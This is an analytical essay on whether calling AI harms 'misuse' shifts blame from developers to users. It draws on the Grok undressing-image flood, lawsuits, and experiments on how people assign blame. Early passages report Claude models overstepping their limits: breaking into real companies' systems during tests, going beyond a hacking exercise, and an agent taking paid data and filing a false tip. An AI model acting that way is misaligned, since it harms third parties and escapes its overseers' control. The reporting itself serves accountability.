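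Suppose a two-person research firm had asked for the same statistics project. The firm would have wanted only an ordinary analysis, but its agent would have taken data that the agency charges for. Anthropic's usage policy makes users answer for their agents, so this could count as misuse in the sense of forbidden use, even though the firm meant no harm.

The policy has some justification, because a firm that uses an agent chooses the task, decides what the agent can reach, and can check its work. A firm that gives an agent its bank details and leaves it unsupervised deserves some of the blame for what follows. But Anthropic built Claude, wrote the instructions for its own test, and still took more than ten weeks to find the false tip. A small customer would be much less likely to notice something similar.

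Some of the more serious incidents happened in tests where people had asked models to hack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real companies or other third parties. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four cases. A second search started from about 481 million and found no others as serious.

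The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a separate hacking exercise that targeted a piece of data on a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

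In both sets of tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic normally uses. This complicates the neglect complaint, because a filter that blocks cyberattacks can work whether the idea came from a criminal or from the model itself. Such filters might have stopped some of these intrusions, but they would have been less likely to stop the false tip, which was a few polite sentences in a web form.

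The label given to an incident can hide these differences. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (OECD, 2026), a machine-written entry in an incident monitor, attributes the break-ins to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. The misconfiguration explains how the models got online, but not what they did there.

Anthropic did not blame anyone outside the company for the incidents it disclosed in October. It suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations and acknowledged that alignment training alone was not yet enough. It deserves credit for this, but it was also the user in these cases, so it had nobody else to blame. A better test will be how it responds when a paying customer's agent does the same thing.

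### What misuse safeguards cost developers

Defenders of AI companies can reply that real safeguards are expensive, and that a company interested only in shifting blame wouldn't build them, since it could just publish a list of forbidden uses.

To limit misuse, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, and the model's score on a hacking test fell. This probably made the model less useful to some honest customers, because people who defend computer systems may want those skills as much as attackers do.

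Leaving material out of training is a safeguard that suits an open model. Moonshot later published the weights, so it cannot apply filters or account bans to copies that other people run, but those copies still lack the omitted material unless someone trains them on it.

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations that would use it to secure their software, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. This meant giving up customers, since Anthropic could presumably have sold access much more widely. The danger was real even if, as sceptics might suspect, the announcement was good publicity. The model ran commands on a university's server without anyone asking it to break in.

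Anthropic moved from the restriction to a less costly approach fairly soon. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Still, two months is a long time to hold back a leading product in this industry, and the delay gave defenders a head start.

These costs are good evidence that developers treat misuse as more than an excuse. The safeguards also benefit third parties, who can't protect themselves by reading a chatbot's terms or checking its answers. For example, a hospital has no need to sue if its systems stay up because an attacker couldn't get access to Mythos.

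Safeguards against bad actors are weaker evidence against the complaint about neglect, because a company can spend heavily on stopping hackers and too little on reducing flattery. The commercial incentives also differ, since refusing to help with cyberattacks doesn't affect most customers, whereas making a chatbot less flattering would change the product for everyone. Some participants in the study by Shi and colleagues preferred the manipulative answers because they found them comforting, convenient or entertaining. A developer that removed such answers might lose customers who like them to a rival that kept them.

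## The Grok image editor: user sanctions and product changes

At the end of 2025, people on Elon Musk's social network X began using Grok to undress strangers in photographs. Musk and X first threatened to punish the users, then began changing the product several days later. The delay allows a rough comparison of the two responses.

### How the images spread

That December, X gave all its users Grok's tools for making and editing images, according to a Virginia lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026). A user could reply to someone else's photograph with "@grok put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the edited picture in the same conversation.

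Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a picture of herself in a red dress on New Year's Eve. The next day she saw users asking Grok to strip her to a bikini and assumed it would refuse. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026) reports that nearly naked pictures of her soon circulated on X. When she protested, copycats asked Grok for more explicit ones.

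Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report that Grok's public account posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

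The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and classed 65% as sexualised, using a broader definition that included men, children and people in swimwear. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for mistakes in judging age.

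Two quicker counts came out earlier. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh analysed one day's images and found about 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or "nudifying", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Reuters reporters looked at ten minutes of public requests on 2 January and found 102 attempts to put people in bikinis. Grok complied fully at least 21 times and partly in seven more cases. At that rate, Grok would produce about 170 images an hour, a fortieth of Oh's figure. The trend may have grown in the few days between the two counts, and Reuters probably missed most of the requests.

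### The threats of 3 January

A designer who posts on X as DogeDesigner defended Grok with the neutral-tool argument, writing, "A pen doesn’t decide what gets written. The person holding it does." Musk replied to the post, as Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* recounts. He warned on 3 January that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content".

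X's safety account repeated the warning and said that X removes illegal content, permanently suspends accounts and works with the police. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reported that X was holding users responsible and had announced no fixes at that point.

The comparison with uploading leaves out Grok's role. Someone who uploads an illegal picture already has it, and X only hosts it. With Grok, the company's model made the picture and the company's account published it.

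Musk's threat also covered only illegal content, and a fake picture of an adult in a bikini may not break any American law. Most people making such pictures could reasonably have thought the threat didn't apply to them. The day before, Musk had replied with laughing emojis to bikini edits of famous people, including himself.

According to DiResta and Szóka's *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability* (2026), X suspended some users, notably for images on or near the border of child sexual abuse material. But nobody outside the company could see how many. Wayne Unger, a law professor writing in the Jamaica Gleaner's *Grok produces sexualised photos of women and minors for users on X* (2026), said it wasn't clear what action X had taken against any user.

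### The design choices critics named

Critics said the flood resulted from decisions about the product. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) told regulators that it came from "foreseeable and purposeful choices" by people at the company, and was not a case of "AI gone rogue". The group had some reason to warn against blaming the machine, because news reports had quoted an "apology" from Grok for a sexualised picture of two young girls. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out that Grok had written the apology because a user asked for it, and that xAI itself had said nothing.

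One of these choices was to publish Grok's pictures automatically. Salvaggio (2026) observes in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster* that Photoshop and most image generators don't post their output to the internet. On X, a harasser could have Grok post a picture under the victim's own photograph, and she would get a notification each time.

X also made editing very easy by adding a button for editing with Grok to pictures in people's posts, shortly before the flood of images began. Apps that undress people in photos had existed for years, but they mostly required some effort or payment.

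A third choice was the wording of Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Virginia says the prompt told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily imply that someone is underage. This guidance is defensible for a chatbot that answers written questions, since most people asking about teenagers mean no harm, but much harder to defend for a tool that edits photographs of real people, where a mistake about a person's age can produce an illegal image.

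Critics also point to "spicy mode", which xAI introduced in August 2025 for making adult content. That month, a group of organisations warned xAI that it was close to causing a flood of nonconsensual deepfakes. Spicy mode was part of Grok's separate image generator, so it can't directly explain what Grok's account did on X, but it does show that xAI had chosen to allow sexual material that other developers refused to make.

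Salvaggio notes that Grok labelled some images as unsuitable for work, so users had to click to see them. X therefore had software that could recognise at least some of these images, and could have used it to block them.

xAI could answer that software can recognise a bikini but not a lack of consent. That is true, but X had a good clue about consent. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, found that when people mentioned Grok in a reply, 97.5% of the time they were replying to someone else's post. These figures cover every kind of question to Grok, not only requests for pictures, but X could tell in each case whether the person asking for an edit had posted the photograph. It could have limited edits to people's own pictures, or asked the person who posted the picture for permission.

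### What X changed

On 8 or 9 January, depending on the source, X limited image creation by Grok's public account to paying subscribers. Virginia later said that this "simply made that generation profitable". The criticism is partly fair, because a paywall doesn't change which pictures Grok will make for those who pay. But it presumably also gave X payment details that could help identify offenders, so it was partly a measure against users.

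On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X also said it would stop users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where such pictures are illegal.

Matthews (2026) reported that free users could still edit pictures on X with the button the day after the changes. The new rules did not cover Grok's own app and website, and a researcher at AI Forensics, a European non-profit, could still use the website to put a person from an uploaded photograph in a bikini.

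X was also slow to remove the images. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still accessible on 15 January, although X had promised on 3 January to remove such material.

### Comparing the two responses

The table lists the main measurements in order. The first and third come from AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), and the last two come from tests by Reuters reporters, described in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

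| Dates | Company's latest step | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 25 December to 1 January | None | About half of sampled images on X showed people in minimal attire |
| One day around 5 January | Threats to users | Grok posted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour on X |
| 13–14 January | Paywall | Under 10% of sampled images on X showed people in minimal attire |
| 14–16 January | Editing block on X | Grok's chatbot complied with 45 of 55 test requests |
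| 27–28 January | Editing block on X | Grok's chatbot complied with 29 of 43 test requests |

A few days after the threats, Grok was still posting thousands of sexualised images an hour. It is unclear whether the threats slowed the rate. Oh's figure of 6,700 an hour is lower than the average of about 8,300 implied by the estimate of 1.8 million over nine days, but the two counts aren't comparable enough to show a fall. Oh classed 85% of Grok's images as sexualised, according to TechSpot, about twice the share that Conger and colleagues found.

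A clear drop in the number of images followed the paywall. AI Forensics found that verified users, who are mostly paying subscribers, made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If verified users had kept making images at the same rate and everyone else had stopped, the total would have fallen by 78%.

A paywall doesn't so easily explain why the share of pictures showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to under a tenth. AI Forensics infers that X had added some safeguards by then. X didn't announce its editing block until 14 January, so it may have switched on part of it earlier, although it's also possible that subscribers simply asked for different pictures. If both figures are right, the number of such images on X fell by more than 95%:

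$$1 - 0.22 \times \frac{0.10}{0.50} \approx 0.96$$

Musk's threat applied to anyone using Grok, but the editing block applied only on X. In tests by Reuters, six men and three women on its staff gave Grok's chatbot clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. Grok complied with 82% of requests in the first round and 67% in the second. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests. Their refusals show that a safer design was available, which is relevant to the legal tests for a design defect.

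These tests measure how Grok responds to requests, not how many people make them, so they can't show whether users of the app were more careful after the threat. It is unsurprising that a tool makes fewer pictures when it refuses to make them. But the refusals matter to victims, because a block that works prevents the picture whether or not the person asking fears punishment.

The comparison has other weaknesses. People might have lost interest in the joke by mid-January anyway. Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator had opened an investigation, which put more pressure on users as well as the company. The paywall and the safeguards also came too close together to separate their effects with confidence.

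The episode was also a poor test of user sanctions in general. The threat was vague, didn't cover legal pictures, and had less than a week to work before the paywall. Police investigations take months, and news of arrests, like those xAI cited when it sued Terry Harwood in July, may deter people better than a post by Musk. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that threatening users didn't bring the images under control in the days when X relied on threats, and that changes to the product appear to have done so on X.

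### xAI's defence

Musk gave the fullest version of the company's position on 14 January, in a statement that TechRadar reproduced. He said that Grok "does not spontaneously generate images" and acts only on users' requests, and that it refuses to produce anything illegal because it follows the laws of each country or state. He added that if "adversarial hacking" of prompts makes Grok do something unexpected, "we fix the bug immediately".

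The statement about requests is correct, so each of these pictures had a user who deserves blame. But it doesn't help much in deciding how Grok should respond to a request. A pharmacist also supplies medicines only when customers ask, and people still expect her to turn some away.

Musk's claim about illegal content is harder to assess. Reuters didn't ask for nudity or sexual acts, so Grok could have complied with every request in the tests without breaking American law. But some of the reporters were in Britain, where users can face prosecution for creating sexualised images without consent, and the reporters told Grok that the subjects had not agreed. In 17 of the 45 cases in the first round, Grok produced the image after a reporter had said it was for degrading someone, so xAI can't argue that its model lacked information about the purpose in those cases.

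Musk also said he was aware of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's figures don't refute this, because the center counted images of children in swimwear and underwear. His statement is harder to reconcile with Bouchaud's report, which describes Grok complying with a sexually explicit request about a picture of an apparent teenager.

AI Forensics found that users didn't need to hack Grok, because simple requests worked. Some people did trade prompts for getting around its limits, and Virginia complains that the company was slow to respond. But those attacks don't account for the millions of ordinary requests that Grok granted.

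The company fixed part of the problem within about two weeks. Musk said that Grok should allow some nudity of imaginary adults, as in films, but not of real people. If that was always the company's rule, Grok's images violated it on a huge scale, and the company should have noticed sooner.

### Lawsuits over the images

Victims began suing within weeks. A woman using the name Jane Doe filed a *Class Action Complaint* (2026) against xAI on 23 January on behalf of herself and others whose images Grok had edited to undress them. Three more plaintiffs, two of them minors, filed another *Class Action Complaint* (2026) on 16 March. In September a federal judge in California refused xAI's request to pause a proposed class action by women or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

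Unlike X, many public authorities wanted action against both users and the product. In January a large group of American attorneys general asked xAI how it would make Grok incapable of producing these images and how it would act against users who had made illegal ones. They also wanted every X user to be able to decide whether Grok could edit their pictures, according to the D.C. Attorney General's office's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit* images. India made similar demands about both users and the product, as Chan (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*.

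In March the city of Baltimore sued xAI under its consumer protection law, accusing the company of promoting Grok as safe for everyday people (Insurance Journal, 2026). Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and SpaceXSI (formerly xAI) on 23 November. Like the states suing OpenAI, these two focus on whether the company told consumers the truth about its safeguards.

Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). Oregon could win on this second claim even if SpaceXSI had never promised anything. Oregon law allows penalties of up to $25,000 for each wilful violation, ten times Virginia's maximum.

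Virginia criticizes the design most bluntly, alleging that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". Both states' complaints rely heavily on news reports, so they add little independent evidence about what happened in January. The states' investigators or the courts may still obtain internal documents that would provide such evidence.

SpaceXSI replied that it had acted promptly to tighten its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the image tool, and that those who try to make such material should face prosecution. On 3 January the company had mentioned only user sanctions, but it now mentions product changes as well. The phrase "found ways" suggests that the misuse took ingenuity, but most of these users had only typed a short request.

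### Laws aimed at the system

The main American law on such images, the Take It Down Act of 2025, mostly treats them as something users post. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of real people, including fakes, without their consent, and since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. Grok doesn't fit this approach well, because the user only asked for the picture and Grok's account posted it. DiResta and Szóka add that the law doesn't require an AI provider to stop anyone from making another version of the same picture.

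Minnesota took the opposite approach. Its law, in force since 1 August 2026, can make a company liable for $500,000 each time someone accesses, downloads or uses a tool that breaks the rules. xAI sued to block it five days before it took effect. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) reports that Judge Donovan Frank refused an emergency order, mainly because the company had waited nearly three months, and scheduled a hearing for 19 August on whether to suspend the law.

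xAI has a reasonable complaint about the drafting. The law isn't limited to images made without consent, so it might cover a woman who edits a photograph of herself. The Minnesota branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, which had supported an earlier version, turned against the final one.

xAI also told the court that it would have "no practical choice but to restrict" Grok's image editing if the law took effect. That is evidence that liability can push a developer to change its product, though perhaps further than it should. It is only a statement of intent, however, and when Techdirt wrote about the case just after the law took effect, the company had announced no changes.

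The European Union's ban on AI "nudification" apps began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission. Legislators added it to the AI Act, and it also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban targets the system as well as the user, so a company can't comply just by suspending the accounts of people who misuse its product. The ban clearly covers an app that only undresses people, but Grok has many other uses, so regulators may have to decide how good its safeguards must be to comply.

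## Evidence that the framing moves blame and serves developers

Critics of misuse framing claim that it changes whom people blame and that developers use it for that reason. Several experiments bear on the first claim, but none tests the word "misuse" by giving everyone the same facts and telling only some people that the user misused the system. The closest ones compare describing AI as a tool with describing it as more like a person.

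### Tool wording and agent wording

In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a portrait made with AI for $432,500, about 40 times its estimate. All the money went to the art collective that sold it, although a young programmer had put similar code online. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) used a story based on this sale to test how wording affects the way people assign responsibility. About 320 people read the story, which described the AI either as a tool used by a human artist or as an artist in its own right.

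People who read the tool version gave more responsibility to the human artist and less to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm. Both differences are a little under 0.4 standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen reader of the tool version would hold the artist more responsible than a randomly chosen reader of the other version about 60% of the time. The effect was larger when participants divided $400,000 in awards or fines, at roughly 0.6 standard deviations for the artist and 0.5 for the technologist.

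This is the best experimental support for the critics, since the artist roughly corresponds to a user and the technologist to a developer. But the second version used different vocabulary and also had the AI act more independently, and Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. If an AI system really does more of the work by itself, holding its user less responsible is reasonable. The artist also trained the algorithm, which most chatbot users never do, and the worst outcome in the story was a fine for breaking copyright law.

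A larger and more recent experiment found almost no effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 718 people seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems. Some read versions full of human-like wording. Others read versions edited to say, for example, that people used a model to perform a task, rather than that the model performed it. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility for harms such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer false information. With the results for both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on the ranking of any of the three. For language models alone, it favoured no effect on developers but was inconclusive about users and the AI.

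The experiment doesn't show that its rankings would have detected a change in how readers assigned responsibility if a text had caused one. To check that a single reading session could change opinions at all, Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people alarming articles about AI catastrophes. These readers became more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and about safety testing, but they hardly changed how they ranked users and developers. A ranking also stays the same when someone goes from blaming the developer slightly more than the user to blaming the developer far more.

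The two results may be compatible. Epstein and colleagues varied the description of the system people were judging, whereas Hou and colleagues varied background reading about AI in general. A company's statement after a death is more like the descriptions in Epstein's study, because it describes what the company's product did in that case.

People don't seem especially inclined to blame users without encouragement. In one scenario from Shi and colleagues' study of manipulative chatbots, a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor. Of the 34 participants, 22 held the company responsible, eight the model and only two the user. More participants blamed the user in a scenario about excessive flattery, where six held the person who believed the chatbot responsible. One participant also said that a disclaimer put the company in "a grey area". This is a single remark from a small study, but it describes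 the effect critics suspect disclaimers have.

### Leaving the developer out of the story

Misuse framing can also influence people through what it leaves out. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people to judge stories in which an AI system hacked bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had only asked the AI to make money, and the AI chose to hack, the user's rating fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74.

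Carro and Lagnado then added the developer to the stories. In the story where the user ordered the crime, the developer had learned from its own tests that the system could attack banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. New participants blamed the user most, but still rated the developer's blame at about 78. In the story about making money, the developer had skipped the tests, and participants rated its blame at about 82.

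Adding the developer also lowered the ratings for the user. The drop was clear when the user had only asked for money, and smaller when the user had ordered the hacking. If this holds outside the experiment, a company could increase the blame on a user by not mentioning its own decisions, without saying anything false or using the word "misuse". However, the developer was at fault in both stories, so the experiment can't show how people would judge a developer that had tested its system carefully and fixed the problems it found.

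Members of the public may overlook developers' decisions even without a company's help. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 Americans using 24 scenarios based on the kinds of failure in real incidents. Participants were widely aware of failures they could see in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that came from earlier choices about design and release, such as how a developer had collected its data. This makes it easier for a company to keep those choices out of view, but it also means that misuse framing isn't the only reason people overlook them.

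*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports that how much people blamed an AI system's developer depended partly on how much control they thought the developer had over the system's decisions. People might therefore blame developers less if they believed a claim like David Sacks's that developers can't know how people use their products.

Misuse framing would not be hard to test directly. Researchers could give all participants the same description of a shooting, including what the chatbot answered and what the company knew. One group would then read a company statement that calls the event misuse, another a statement of the same length that avoids the word, and a third no statement. Participants would rate the user's and the company's blame separately, and say who should pay and who should prevent the next case. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that the word itself shifts blame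 is plausible but unproven.

### Blaming the machine

Some critics worry about the opposite description, in which AI is an agent rather than a tool. The philosopher Wasserziehr argues in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* that treating AI as a moral agent makes people forget that it is a tool built by people with interests of their own. He thinks that the more people humanise AI, the easier it becomes for its creators to avoid responsibility, so on this view calling AI a tool keeps attention on the company.

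Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, make a similar argument for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group. They describe a mother who asked ChatGPT to report what had gone wrong after her son's conversations with it became delusional. It produced long answers admitting that it had failed him. They point out that a chatbot can't look back on its conduct in this way and only writes text resembling an admission. Such an answer could leave the mother feeling that someone had accepted responsibility when OpenAI had said nothing.

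Institutions do sometimes blame the machine. In 2020 Stanford Medical Center included only seven of its more than 1,300 resident physicians in the first round of COVID-19 vaccinations, although residents were treating patients and some of the people chosen were working from home. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, recounts that the hospital's leaders apologised and blamed a "very complex" algorithm, though someone had decided to use that algorithm and act on its list.

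Joo tested whether describing an AI system as human-like helps the company behind it. In one experiment, 101 people read about a video service whose AI had shown violent clips to a three-year-old. Half of them read a version that called the AI Tony and described it as a fun-loving guy who played the guitar. Participants then divided 100% of the responsibility among five parties.

| Party | Share with a plain description | Share with a human-like description |
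|---|---|---|
| The AI | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| The company's AI management team | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| The programmer | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| The company | 29.5% | 23.2% |
| The government | 11.2% | 11.1% |

The company's share of the blame fell by about six points, or 0.34 standard deviations. This evidence is weak because Joo used a one-sided test, which gave a p-value of 0.045. The more usual two-sided test would give about 0.09, above the conventional threshold. The company also benefited less than the drop in its own share suggests, because blame for its management team and the programmer stayed about the same or rose, so the combined share of all three fell from 83% to 79%.

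In another of Joo's experiments, participants rated each party separately, so blaming the AI more didn't require them to blame anyone else less. They still blamed a human-like AI more, but the company's rating didn't fall and, if anything, rose slightly. The apparent benefit to the company may therefore depend on making people divide a fixed amount of responsibility. Misuse framing also depends on treating responsibility as fixed. None of Joo's stories gave participants the option of blaming a user.

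The art experiment also counts against a simple version of Wasserziehr's charge. Describing the AI as an agent made people hold the technologist *more* responsible, and the artist benefited. Perhaps people who picture an AI acting by itself start to wonder who made it that way.

A court can't order an AI system to pay, so it matters in practice whom jurors blame instead. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI itself. Nguyen and colleagues then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system.

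One juror first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI as an option, the same juror assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. The company's share fell even though the AI's 15% had to be redistributed. If the company had taken on that 15%, a victim with a $100,000 loss could have recovered $90,000 under comparative fault, but under the juror's final figures she could recover only $75,000.

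How common this is depends on how the AI's share of the blame should be reassigned. Of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, 73% moved some of its share to the victim or the user, which counts as shifting blame if the company should take on all of it. Only 27% gave the victim or the user more than a proportional increase in everyone's share would have. I put more weight on the lower figure, because scaling up the other shares needn't reflect a wish to spare the company. The experiment also had no comparison group that divided the fault twice without a new instruction, so some of the changes may just be second thoughts.

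Still, the result suggests a limit to California's AB 316, which stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. Even without that defense, some jurors may blame the user or even the victim instead of the developer.

Killoran and Park think people who blame AI often give investigators useful information. Someone who says "I don't know how it works" may be pointing to poor transparency. A nurse who says she couldn't change what the system decided may be pointing to a design that took away too much of her authority. They agree that an AI system can't be morally responsible, but they want institutions to treat these complaints as clues about which people made which decisions. Their opinion article doesn't test whether institutions learn more this way.

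Their main example shows that the effect of calling AI a tool depends on who says it. The families suing UnitedHealth allege that its algorithm had a 90% error rate and that the insurer counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the algorithm was only a guide, with human reviewers making every decision. Because UnitedHealth was itself the user, describing the algorithm as a tool leaves the decisions with the company, whereas a developer that calls its chatbot a tool attributes the decisions to somebody outside the company.

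### Credit and individual responsibility

*Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry*, a 2023 commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, argues that someone who gets a model to write a good essay deserves less credit than if she had written it herself, but someone who uses a model carelessly or maliciously can still deserve full blame. This is an ethical argument, not an experimental finding. It supports holding users responsible even when the model produces most of the work, but it doesn't excuse developers.

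Developers can also assign responsibility unevenly by taking credit when a customer does something admirable with their model and blaming the customer when the result is terrible. Joo cites research that found a similar pattern in individuals. People who had made a decision jointly with an AI tended to claim responsibility for good outcomes and assign it to the AI for bad ones. But wording alone doesn't produce this asymmetry. In the art experiment, calling the AI a tool moved responsibility towards the artist to a similar extent whether the picture sold at a prestigious auction or broke copyright law, so a developer that always called its product a tool would give up credit as well as blame.

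Misuse framing might also affect which laws people support. The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein argued in *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022) that governments and researchers had focused too much on changing individual behaviour and too little on changing the rules and systems people live under. They also argued that companies encourage this focus on individuals because it protects them from regulation. One of their examples is the personal "carbon footprint", which the oil company BP promoted.

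Experiments on climate policy give this argument mixed support. *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) found that people were less likely to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a mild measure that steered households towards green energy. The effect disappeared when people learned how little the mild measure would achieve. But *Moderating spillover* (Sparkman, Attari and Weber, 2021) concluded that focusing on personal behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it.

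The first result suggests that voters who think account bans and warnings will stop most harm from AI may see less need for laws on how AI is designed, so it matters whether companies exaggerate what those measures achieve. But many of the people Li and colleagues surveyed wanted users and the public to help deal with AI's risks and also wanted governments and companies to act.

### Whether developers choose the framing because it helps them

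A self-interested motive doesn't make a claim false. A locksmith who blames burglars for burglary is right, even though he has an interest in saying so. Motive matters more when outsiders can't check a claim, as when a company says its safeguards were reasonable but doesn't share the evidence. Some patterns of behaviour would be more likely if a company chose its words for convenience.

One such pattern would be developers calling a system a tool in court and something grander in advertisements. xAI called Grok a "neutral tool" when it sued Terry Harwood in July 2026. A year earlier, it had added "companions" to Grok's app, including a flirtatious anime character. OpenAI called ChatGPT "a general-purpose tool" after the Florida State lawsuit, but it had launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and advertised it as able to think and act. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji see such language as industry marketing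 meant to make AI sound more capable than it is.

These descriptions are less contradictory than they sound. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence while people still set its aims and limits. A carmaker can likewise advertise a car's speed and later tell a court, without contradicting itself, that the driver chose to speed. Incompatible claims about the same ability would be more damaging, for example if a company advertised that its companion chatbot notices when a user is sad and then told a court that no chatbot could have recognised a user's distress. The xAI and OpenAI statements shift emphasis in convenient ways, but they contain no contradiction that blatant.

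A company that used the framing only to avoid responsibility would also probably refuse expensive duties that follow from it. The record is mixed. Moonshot gave up some of its model's hacking ability to limit misuse, and Anthropic held back a leading model for about two months. But OpenAI supported the Illinois bill that would have protected developers from some lawsuits, and Altman spoke against making developers vet their systems before release. Developers seem readier to work on preventing misuse than to accept legal penalties for failing to prevent it. Self-interest would explain this, because a company can choose how much to spend on safeguards but can't control what a jury awards. A sincere belief that liability would keep useful products off the market would also explain it.

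Some people with nothing to gain from the developers' case also support parts of it. The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended the neutrality of technology because he was concerned that people were blaming machines for their own choices. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model often can't distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one, but they still want AI companies to bear some of the costs of misuse. The factual parts of the developers' case therefore have independent support, while the conclusion that developers owe nothing has much less.

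Some people who want developers held liable also call chatbots tools. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji want chatbots described as products so that their makers will face liability, and their organisation has published a model bill to that effect. They aren't neutral, since they are campaigning for a law, but they don't use the word "tool" to protect OpenAI. The word alone therefore doesn't excuse the company when an executive uses it. The excuse depends on what the executive says about the user and leaves out about the company.

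Companies' disclosures to investors are another useful comparison, because shareholders can sue a company that hides a serious risk from them. In its annual report for 2023, Microsoft warned that inadequate AI development or deployment practices, whether its own or other companies', could harm individuals or society. This is hard to reconcile with the view that only users cause harm. The warning shows that Microsoft knows its own choices can contribute to harm, but it isn't an admission of wrongdoing, because lawyers list every risk they can think of. To show bad faith, critics would need something more specific, such as a filing in which a company describes a particular kind of misuse as likely while its lawyers tell a court that nobody could have foreseen it.

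## Dividing responsibility between developers and users

Developers aren't the only people who argue for putting most of the responsibility on users.

### The case for user responsibility

The user decides what to do with the system. Ingram, in *We shouldn’t blame AI for the stupid things that people do*, compares AI to a hammer, which can be used to build a house or kill someone, and wants people to blame "the doer, not the tool". He recalls news stories that blamed Craigslist, a classified ads website, for robberies and murders because the criminals had found their victims there. The criminals could have used a telephone instead, and nobody would have blamed the phone company. The user also knows what a request is for, which the model often can't infer.

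Ingram makes an exception for an intermediary that could have anticipated the outcome, such as a newspaper that printed an ad from a man "looking for house to rob". That exception covers many of the disputed chatbot cases, in which the user allegedly told the chatbot what he had in mind. Unlike a phone company, which doesn't listen to its customers' calls, a chatbot has to process every message to answer it.

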